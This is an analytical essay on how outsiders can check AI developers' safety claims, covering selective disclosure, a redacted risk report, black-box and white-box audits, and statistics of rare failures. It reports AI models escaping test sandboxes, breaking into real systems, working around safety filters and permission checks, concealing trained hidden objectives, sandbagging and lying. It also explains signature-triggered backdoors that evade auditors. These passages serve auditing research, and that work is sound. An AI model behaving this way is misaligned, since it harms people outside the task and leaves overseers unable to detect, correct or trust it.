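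In the last row, the reader knows that the developer ran ten tests and publishes every pass, so the reader can work out that the model failed the other five. A safe model would almost never fail that many. The same five passes can therefore be good evidence of safety or very strong evidence of danger, depending on facts the developer may not have disclosed.

A developer can help readers by stating how many tests it ran and how it chose which ones to publish. But readers have to take the developer's word for this unless the developer committed to a list of tests before running them.

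### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that hiding bad results shouldn't work. Sanford Grossman, in "The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality", and Paul Milgrom, in "Good News and Bad News", made it independently in 1981 about sellers who know more than their customers about a product's quality.

Suppose each developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally common. If nobody publishes a score, readers will assume every developer has the average, 50. Any developer with a higher score gains by publishing it. Then only scores below 50 are missing, so readers will assume a silent developer has about 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing too, which lowers the average of the silent ones to 12.5. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to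 gain. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for system cards, readers could treat every missing result as the worst possible one, and developers would have no reason to leave any out.

The argument has five premises. Developers can withhold a score but can't publish a false one. Readers know that the developer has a score. Publishing a score takes no money or effort. Everyone agrees about which scores are good. Finally, when a developer withholds a score, readers draw the right conclusion, and developers expect them to.

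The first premise is doubtful for system cards because readers can't verify most scores from the text. A developer with a score of 10 could claim 90 instead of staying silent. Laws against false statements and the risk that an employee will expose the lie discourage this, but they don't let readers check the number.

Ronald Dye examined the second premise in "Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information" (1985). If readers aren't sure that a firm has any information, a firm with bad news can stay silent and hope that they mistake it for one with no news. It is possible to calculate how much protection this gives. Let q be the probability that a developer never ran the test, and let t be the score that readers assume when a developer is silent. Developers with scores above t will publish. The silent group then consists of developers that never ran the test, whose models would have scored 50 on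 average, and developers that scored below t, whose average is t/2. Readers' assumption is correct on average when:

t = [q × 50 + (1 − q) × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [q + (1 − q) × (t/100)]

If q is zero, t is also zero and the unraveling is complete, as before. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the developer never ran the test, t is about 24. Nearly a quarter of the developers that ran it can then hide their results, and readers will treat a developer that hides a score of 3 as if it had scored 24. If the chance is 50 percent, t rises to about 41.

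Readers of system cards often don't know what a developer has measured, especially inside the company. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that evidence on how far AI has automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The report adds that the first transparency laws for advanced AI don't focus on this subject. By Dye's reasoning, a rule that made developers list their measurements would be useful even if it let them withhold the results, because readers would then know when a developer had chosen not to publish a result.

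Uncertainty about what a firm knows also affects when it publishes. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) models a firm whose investors don't know whether or when it has received information. Bad news about the market can make the firm publish at once, because investors then assume less of a silent firm, and a mediocre result that was not worth publishing before may now look good by comparison. Good news about the market makes the firm wait. If AI developers behave the same way, a result they publish just after bad news for the industry may be months old.

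The third premise fails whenever publishing helps a rival or a criminal. Suppose publishing harms a developer as much as losing 30 points from its score would. A developer with a score of 60 then gains nothing by publishing, because readers will assume that silent developers, whose scores now range from 0 to 60, average 30. Robert Verrecchia set out a model of this kind in "Discretionary Disclosure" (1983). When this harm is large, many silent developers have decent results, and a reader who assumes the worst about all of them will usually be wrong.

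Developers may also not know which results their audience wants, and Bond and Zeng (2018) argue in *Silence is Safest* that silence can then be the safer choice. For example, a high figure for how much AI speeds up a company's research might please investors but alarm regulators, so the company could withhold it without regarding it as good or bad. Even the best performers can stay silent. Bond and Zeng cite a study in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while those with fairly good ratings did so to distinguish themselves from worse ones.

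Experimental evidence also counts against the fifth premise. In "Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?" (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had one participant see a number and either reveal it truthfully or stay silent, while another tried to guess it. The first participant earned more when the guess was higher. Those with low numbers often stayed silent, and the guessers, who knew the rules, guessed too high on average when they did. Readers of a system card have a harder task, because nobody tells them which numbers are missing.

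If the law punishes developers for concealing bad news, readers can reasonably draw the opposite inference. They will expect developers to disclose serious problems, so silence will reassure them. But a developer willing to risk the penalty can benefit from this reassurance too.

Anthropic's August report shows that developers sometimes publish bad news. One disclosure, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was that the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons did not cover these contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to ship.

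These disclosures are evidence that Anthropic does not hide every embarrassing fact. They are weaker evidence that it published everything important, since a developer could admit to moderate problems and keep quiet about severe ones. Mowshowitz thought the report was moderately good news overall, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

### The public and private versions of the August 2026 Risk Report

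Anthropic published a redacted version of its August Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, on 14 August 2026. It also gave METR a private version. The two versions differed on whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, which matters because the company's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration. Anthropic had updated that threshold since its previous report in February.

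In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Journalists repeated this conclusion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), a report for investors, said the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It also reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software.

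METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, compares the two versions. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

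METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". It based this on the private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data that Anthropic had shared.

The public sentence was true if Anthropic meant it as a best estimate, since that estimate was below 2. But readers did not learn how close the estimate was to 2 or how uncertain Anthropic was about it. If the central estimate were 1.97, for example, and the uncertainty were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the probability that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46 percent. Anthropic's view that its estimate was probably too high would reduce this somewhat, but a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" might have put the probability at 5 or 10 percent.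 That difference matters because the threshold is meant to give early warning.

Anthropic has a reasonable case. The public version gave the more likely answer, and METR agreed with its conclusion about risk. The company also chose to give METR the text that revealed the difference. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. He thought AI was accelerating the company's work, but that the effect was hard to quantify. He accepted that redactions had made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

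This is a good reason to withhold training metrics and perhaps the exact estimate, but a weaker reason not to disclose that an acceleration above a factor of 2 was plausible. Anthropic had already told its rivals that the acceleration was significant and below 2, and one more sentence about its uncertainty would have taught them little about how to achieve the acceleration.

A sceptical reader might have guessed in August that the figure was close to 2. If the estimate had been 1.2, Anthropic could have reassured people by saying so, and the wording "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests that it couldn't honestly give a much lower limit. This is an example of the unravelling argument, and the same objections apply. Anthropic might have withheld a low figure to avoid telling rivals how its research was going, or because it didn't trust its measurements enough to publish a number. The reader therefore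 could not have been confident in the guess, even though it would have been right.

The public record was also selective because it consisted mostly of models that Anthropic had released. Mowshowitz (2026) explained how this affects estimates of progress in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). With public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise improved at the usual rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that hard to believe and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

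This could happen without anyone hiding a bad score, because companies don't normally publish benchmarks for products they don't sell. The change is also small compared with the other uncertainties. According to Brinsa, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult it assumed the benchmark tasks were, and most of these estimates fitted the data about equally well. The unreleased models are therefore better evidence that the acceleration was continuing than that it had reached any particular value.

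The public still can't read the private version, but there is good reason to believe METR's quotation from it. Anthropic had the original text and the right to redact unpublished information from METR's review, so it could easily have noticed a misquotation and would have had a strong reason to object. But readers waited almost twelve weeks for the quotation, during which Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

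## What tests of the released model can check

A critic who queries the released model gets evidence that the developer didn't select. The critic chooses the questions and can publish every answer, including the failures. Anyone who doubts the result can ask the model the same questions.

Testing the released model can settle some disputes that published documents leave open. Maier could not tell which effort setting had produced the Opus 5 scores on Anthropic's launch page, but someone with the benchmark's questions could run Opus 5 at each setting and see which one gives the reported 29.0 percent. A critic who finds a severe jailbreak can also publish the steps so others can reproduce it.

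Reproducing a benchmark score doesn't rule out inflation, because a model trained on the benchmark's questions would give outsiders the same inflated score. Critics can avoid this problem by writing new questions, but the resulting scores aren't directly comparable with those in the card.

### Differences between the tested model and the released one

Some results in a card come from a version of the model that customers never use. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes misbehaviour by earlier snapshots. If an outsider failed to provoke the same behaviour in the final snapshot, that would cast little doubt on the description, because later training may have removed the behaviour. Few outsiders could run this test, since Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners.

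Two products with the same weights can also behave differently. According to Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. But that average describes ordinary use. A critic who tests hacking or biology will probably trigger the safeguards far more often and may mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

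The effect extends beyond dangerous topics. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post (paddo, 2026), points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because cybersecurity safeguards triggered on unrelated tasks. It adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. A critic who breaks through the public product's defences may therefore learn little about the model named on the card.

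Users don't always know when a safeguard is active. In the first version of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic described limits on the model's usefulness for developing advanced AI models and wrote that these "will not be visible to the user". A researcher measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research could have recorded a poor score without learning why. Two days later, Anthropic revised the card to describe a safeguard that passes requests for this kind of work to an Opus model, so tests of Fable 5 from before and after the change measured different products.

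Developers can also place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's messages. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat website, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A critic who tests the model through the API without those instructions should expect worse results than one who tests it on the website.

Outsiders can't query some versions of the models. The public has no access to the helpful-only variants, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without production safeguards and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. The commercial product may block more of these requests.

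Other tests depend on questions or people that outsiders don't have. Anthropic's ARC-AGI-1 scores for Opus 4.5 come from the ARC Foundation, which tested the model on a semi-private set of puzzles. Restricting access to the puzzles makes it harder for developers to train on them but also stops most critics from repeating the test. For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz quotes a study in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed a task involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) within 16 hours without the model. Even if these 16 people were a random sample of experts, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 54 to 96 percent. To narrow it, a critic would have to recruit more experts and get access to Mythos.

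The Norwegian research centre Simula concludes in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on configurations that the public API doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. When Simula published the analysis, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide because of a US export-control order, so the public couldn't rerun any of the tests.

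### Why a failed replication has several readings

When Fable 5 returned in July, users complained that it had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm took a day to find that the weights were the same but a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The users had noticed a real change in the product but misidentified its cause. Black-box tests can't compare weights directly, so the firm must have partly inferred that they hadn't changed.

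Suppose a developer reports that its model completes 5 percent of malicious requests, and a critic measures 12 percent. The critic should consider several explanations before concluding that the developer's figure is wrong:

| Possible explanation | What the critic can do |
|---|---|
| Chance | Run more requests |
| The two tests used different requests or graded answers differently | Publish the requests and grades, and ask the developer for its own |
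| The effort setting or system prompt differed | Repeat the test at several settings, on the website and through the API |
| A safeguard intervened or another model answered | Look for notices of a fallback, and compare the answers with those of the likely substitute |
| The developer tested another checkpoint or has since changed the product | Repeat the same requests over time; only the developer's records can show which checkpoint it tested |

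The model may also have recognised one of the tests and changed its behaviour. Anthropic hardly estimates this effect for Mythos 5.2, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

The more thoroughly a critic has ruled out these explanations, the more a failed replication should count against a claim. Suppose a reader is 80 percent confident in the developer's figure. If a discrepancy this large would appear 90 percent of the time when the figure was wrong, but also 40 percent of the time when it was right, the reader's confidence should fall to 64 percent. If the critic matches the settings carefully enough to reduce the 40 percent to 10 percent, the same discrepancy should lower the reader's confidence to about 31 percent. The critic often can't match the settings without help, because the developer has not published them.

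### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a critic runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 0.3 percent, and at that rate ten million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the results at this level of confidence, not an estimate of the real rate, which could be zero. If the critic sees one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

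The rule assumes that the critic notices every failure. If the grading catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that trials are independent, which repeated runs of the same prompt often are not. Suppose the 1,000 trials consist of 100 prompts run ten times each, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. This leaves the equivalent of about 182 independent trials and an upper bound of about 1.6 percent.

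The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the trials resemble the uses that matter. The incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests show how much the choice of trials affects the measured rate. Anthropic's first scan found about one incident per 47,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Its later, much wider search found about one per 120 million transcripts, a rate about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic explains that in each one, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access when it was in fact online. A critic would almost certainly never have seen this behaviour by sending the model ordinary requests, but would have had a much better chance by recreating those circumstances.

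Some failures are too rare for most critics to find even in the right setting. In its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in less than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored. An outsider would need at least 30,000 comparable tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

Detecting common failures takes far fewer trials than detecting rare ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the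 rate is about 10 to 36 percent. That is precise enough to show a serious problem in this exercise, but it doesn't give the rate in other exercises. The public could not have repeated the test on Fable 5 because they couldn't turn off its safeguards.

### The sandbox figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

In its November card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that the model reached outside a deliberately weakened test sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026) covered the result in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. The headline's claim of fewer escapes is clearly right compared with Mythos 5, but much less certain compared with Opus 5.5.

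A standard formula gives the number of independent scenarios per model needed to tell two rates apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The formula gives about 120,000 scenarios per model for 3.1 and 3.3 percent, and about 17 for 3.1 and 39 percent. An exact test, which suits such small samples better, needs slightly more than 20 in the second case.

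The percentages also imply a minimum sample size if Anthropic ran the same number of scenarios on Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, marked each one yes or no, and rounded both rates to one decimal place. Under those assumptions, the smallest number of scenarios per model that can produce both 3.1 and 3.3 percent is 359. With 360, for example, Mythos 5.2 would have reached outside the sandbox in 11 scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 12. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, 13 times the reported difference. Even with 1,000 scenarios per model, the margin would be about 1.5 points. If the two models had different numbers of scenarios, this calculation doesn't give a useful minimum.

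Most critics could not afford to detect the smaller difference, 0.2 points. At launch, Anthropic charged $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2. If each scenario used 50,000 output tokens, 120,000 scenarios would cost about $240,000 for this model alone, not counting input tokens, while 21 scenarios would cost $42. But so small a difference has little practical importance, and a critic with $240,000 would learn more by testing new kinds of scenario.

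### *The Verification Tax*

A critic may also want to know whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is right on 80 percent of its answers with 90 percent confidence, the gap is 10 percentage points. Calibration error is the average size of this gap across the model's answers. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a limit on how accurately anyone can measure calibration error.

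Let ε be the share of answers the model gets wrong, and let m be the number of randomly chosen questions for which the auditor knows the right answer. Let L limit how sharply the gap can change as the model's confidence changes. In the worst case, the error of the best possible estimate shrinks in proportion to:

(L × ε ÷ m)^(1/3)

The proof leaves open a logarithmic factor. Because of the cube root, an auditor needs eight times as many questions to halve the error.

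With L = 1 and 10,000 questions, and ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 2.2 percentage points for a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time, which is roughly a fifth of that model's error rate. For a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time, it gives 1 point, which is as large as the error rate. The absolute error is smaller for the better model, but it is larger relative to the gap the auditor is trying to measure.

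Wang also finds that an auditor can't detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate when the number of test questions times the error rate (m × ε) is below about 1. A model that errs once in 1,000 answers has about a 61 percent chance of answering 500 questions without a mistake. If it makes none, the auditor can't tell whether its confidence is justified or slightly too high. The 3/n rule rests on similar reasoning, because a sample so small that it probably contains no failures provides little information about them.

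These results assume that the gap changes smoothly with confidence and, for the lower limit, that most of the model's confidence scores lie near its actual accuracy. They also assume the auditor draws questions at random. If the auditor can instead choose questions according to the model's confidence, the auditor's error shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε ÷ m and no longer depends on L. In the example with a 1 percent error rate, the auditor's error falls from 1 point to 0.1. A critic can choose questions this way through a public interface only if the interface shows how confident the model is.

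The limit applies to calibration, not to every measurement. Wang argues that the typical improvements claimed on seven of 11 major benchmarks are too small to verify, but people usually quote those benchmarks for accuracy, which takes far less data to measure. According to Wang, the smallest difference that MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of 14,042 questions, can detect is 0.6 percentage points for accuracy and more than 2 points for calibration. The theorem also doesn't limit estimates of how often a model causes harm, which is a simple proportion. It can't show whether the test questions resemble real use.

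### Checking which model answered

All these tests assume that the critic is querying the right model. Critics who use a reseller have reason to doubt this. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) cites an audit in which unofficial services that advertised well-known models failed 45.83 percent of the identity checks.

Testers can check whether a service runs the model it claims to by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from the service among many from the reference copy. If both come from the same model, every rank should be equally likely. Too many high or low ranks suggest a difference, but the cause could be another model, extra training, a hidden prompt or quantization (storing the weights less precisely). The method uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest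 provider can't recognise the audit and send its prompts to the genuine model.

A provider can also cheat on only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports results for an earlier test that compares two sets of answers statistically, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the test detected quantization less than 20 percent of the time, and usually close to 5 percent. For larger models, it did no better than chance when the provider substituted 20 percent of the answers. Differences in the software that runs the model could also produce false results.

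A pass on such a test is weak evidence that the model is genuine. If the test flags a substitute 20 percent of the time and a genuine model 5 percent of the time, a pass raises a reader's confidence that the model is genuine from 50 percent to only 54 percent.

Newer methods are better. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for legitimate differences in how honest providers run the same model. It stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 honest services in the main comparison. It also detected when 10 percent of the answers had been replaced, using a few hundred requests that cost cents in API charges. If those 26 were a random sample of honest services, the method could still exceed its false-alarm limit on as many as 11 percent of all honest services. The experiments covered only two model families.

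Xi's method compares how many tokens two services count for the same prompts, so it doesn't need a reference copy of the weights. If the services share a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, the difference should stay constant, since it comes only from the length of their hidden instructions. In August, Xi tested an anonymous model called Ox Alpha, and its counts differed from those of GLM-5.3, a suspected relative, by exactly 75 tokens on both short and long prompts. The developer later confirmed that Ox Alpha was a version of GLM-5.3. Short prompts alone would have wrongly matched three unrelated models, but the full test rejected all six that Xi tried. With only six unrelated models tested, the false-match rate could still be as high as 39 percent. GLM-5.2 also passed, so the test can't separate close relatives.

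A critic can test a model with private weights, such as Opus 5.5, by recording the official API's answers on release day and comparing them with later answers or with a reseller's. This can reveal that the product has changed or that the reseller is serving something else. But the critic has no answers from the checkpoint Anthropic tested for the card, so linking that checkpoint to the released model requires Anthropic's records or a cryptographic proof.

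## What access to weights and training records adds

An auditor who has a model's weights knows which model is answering. The auditor can also remove the product's filters, read the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples). Training records, such as the data and code used in training, add evidence about how the developer made the model.

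### The case against relying on queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which much of the later debate responds to, argues that auditors limited to querying a model tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Queries also test the whole product at once, including its filters. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give for their answers often don't match what produced them.

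This evidence shows that queries miss problems, but the case for white-box access also depends on white-box methods catching some of them. An auditor can use gradients to calculate how a small change to the input would change the output, and so steer towards a harmful answer instead of searching blindly. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training only suppressed, sometimes with very few examples.

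Interpretability tools, which translate activations into something people can understand, can provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics. Querying the model can only yield more conversations without visible pandering. But if a classifier can't predict from the activations whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to that claim.

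The premises about queries are hard to dispute, but the evidence for white-box methods was weaker in 2024, partly because gradient-based methods work better on images than on text. Some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 also came from people who had neither model's weights. They developed an attack on an open model and then tried it on the private ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, on the grounds that the results describe how the system would behave in practice, the same test works on any kind of model, and the developer risks less by allowing it. Black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient, though queries are sometimes enough. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by the same researchers,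 in which a language model with a calculation tool audited small simulated networks equally well with their weights or with queries alone. But networks this simple have less behaviour that an audit by queries could miss.

### Access compared with data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps an auditor compared with data and compute. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied each probe's access to the model, amount of data and number of parameters, and ran every combination 64 times. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the activations of hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, starting with the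 layer nearest the output.

They tried this on three tasks:

- **Fairness:** The probe estimated how far a classifier's average predictions for two groups differed.
- **Manipulation:** The developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input, which the researchers chose to flip the answer while keeping the classifier about equally confident. The probe had to identify these swapped responses.
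- **Lies:** Four open-weight language models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe had to identify wrong answers that a model gave under those instructions to statements it otherwise judged correctly.

The researchers scored the manipulation and lie tasks by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

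| Task | Models audited | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, given a probe of at least 10,000 parameters | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | Average AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps, except for the smallest probes |
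| Lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUROC, and each later one 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

The fairness result is expected on statistical grounds. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. If the auditor compares the averages from n yes-or-no answers, half from each group, the standard error is at most 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four queries and 0.1 for 100.

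Detecting manipulation depended on access, because a yes or no answer doesn't reveal which input produced it. Without more access, the probe did no better than chance, however much data it had. The hidden layer nearest the input added 0.05 to the score, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. The average score of 0.69 is still far from reliable. The probe judged each response on its own, so the result doesn't cover an auditor who can send the same query to the public product and compare the answers.

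For detecting lies, more transcripts could almost make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. The probe scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to recognise from the text.

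The researchers measured these scores on the same kind of lie they used to train the probe. On other kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, the probe scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, and access to hidden layers made it slightly worse. The probe had probably learned details specific to its training examples.

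The drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.67 means the probe would catch about 15 percent of lies instead of 95 percent, if it wrongly flags 5 percent of honest replies in both cases. This assumes that suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow normal distributions with the same spread. An auditor of a new model doesn't know which kind of lie to expect, so a real audit may catch closer to 15 percent.

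Most of the models in the study were tiny classifiers with five input numbers. The study also tested access only up to activations, so it doesn't measure the value of fine-tuning, gradients or training data. It still shows that asking for "more access" is too vague, because the most useful kind of access depends on the claim being checked.

### Games with a known answer

Auditors usually have to find a fault without knowing what it is. Researchers can test this ability by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. Those three had the weights and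 training data, while the fourth had only API access.

This result supports the case for access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, the API-only team would have been the one to fail a quarter of the time. The result therefore favours access over luck by at most 4 to 1. It also doesn't distinguish the value of the weights from that of the training data.

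Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played the same game. An agent with interpretability tools and a way to search the training data succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Both kinds of tool were key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse elsewhere.

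*AuditBench* is a larger successor with results less favourable to white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent with ordinary chat access found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs, with ten guesses per run. In the most successful setup, a second model wrote many pieces of text for the audited model to continue outside the chat format, which raised the rate to 58.0 percent. This method is black-box, but ordinary chat interfaces don't allow it.

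White-box tools raised the auditing agents' success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the group of models that was easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by almost four percentage points. Some tools led the agents to waste time on false leads, although in principle extra access shouldn't hurt, because an auditor can ignore a useless tool. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak model by current standards, and a better auditor might use the same tools well.

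Other games have had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming. They classified one correctly using queries and activations, and two when the rules let them train the models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic researcher classified all five models correctly with the help of an auditing agent, mainly by reading transcripts. But nobody had trained the saboteurs in that game to hide what they were doing.

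Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same behaviours with seven training methods and found that how well interpretability tools worked depended heavily on the training method. The tools often did worse when the researchers had mixed the behaviour into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. The type of fault also matters. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three white-box methods helped an auditing agent find a planted racial bias, but one of them made it harder to find an age bias.

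*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, and it did no better with the tools than with the transcript alone. The researchers found the right answers by editing the prompt and running the model again, which critics can also do with black-box access.

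### Planted behaviour that no auditor can find

In all of these games, a good enough auditor might have found the fault. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that finding the fault isn't always possible. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave on inputs altered in a secret way. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a loan-approval model. That company could then sell customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

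One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The trainer adds a signature check to the model. If one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Under that assumption, the method works on any classifier, and no feasible number of queries will reveal the backdoor. A million clean queries would show only that triggers are rare among ordinary inputs.

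This version isn't designed to stay hidden from someone who can inspect the weights, because the signature check is part of the model and the construction doesn't disguise it. An auditor who recognised the check would know the model had a backdoor but still couldn't trigger it without the key.

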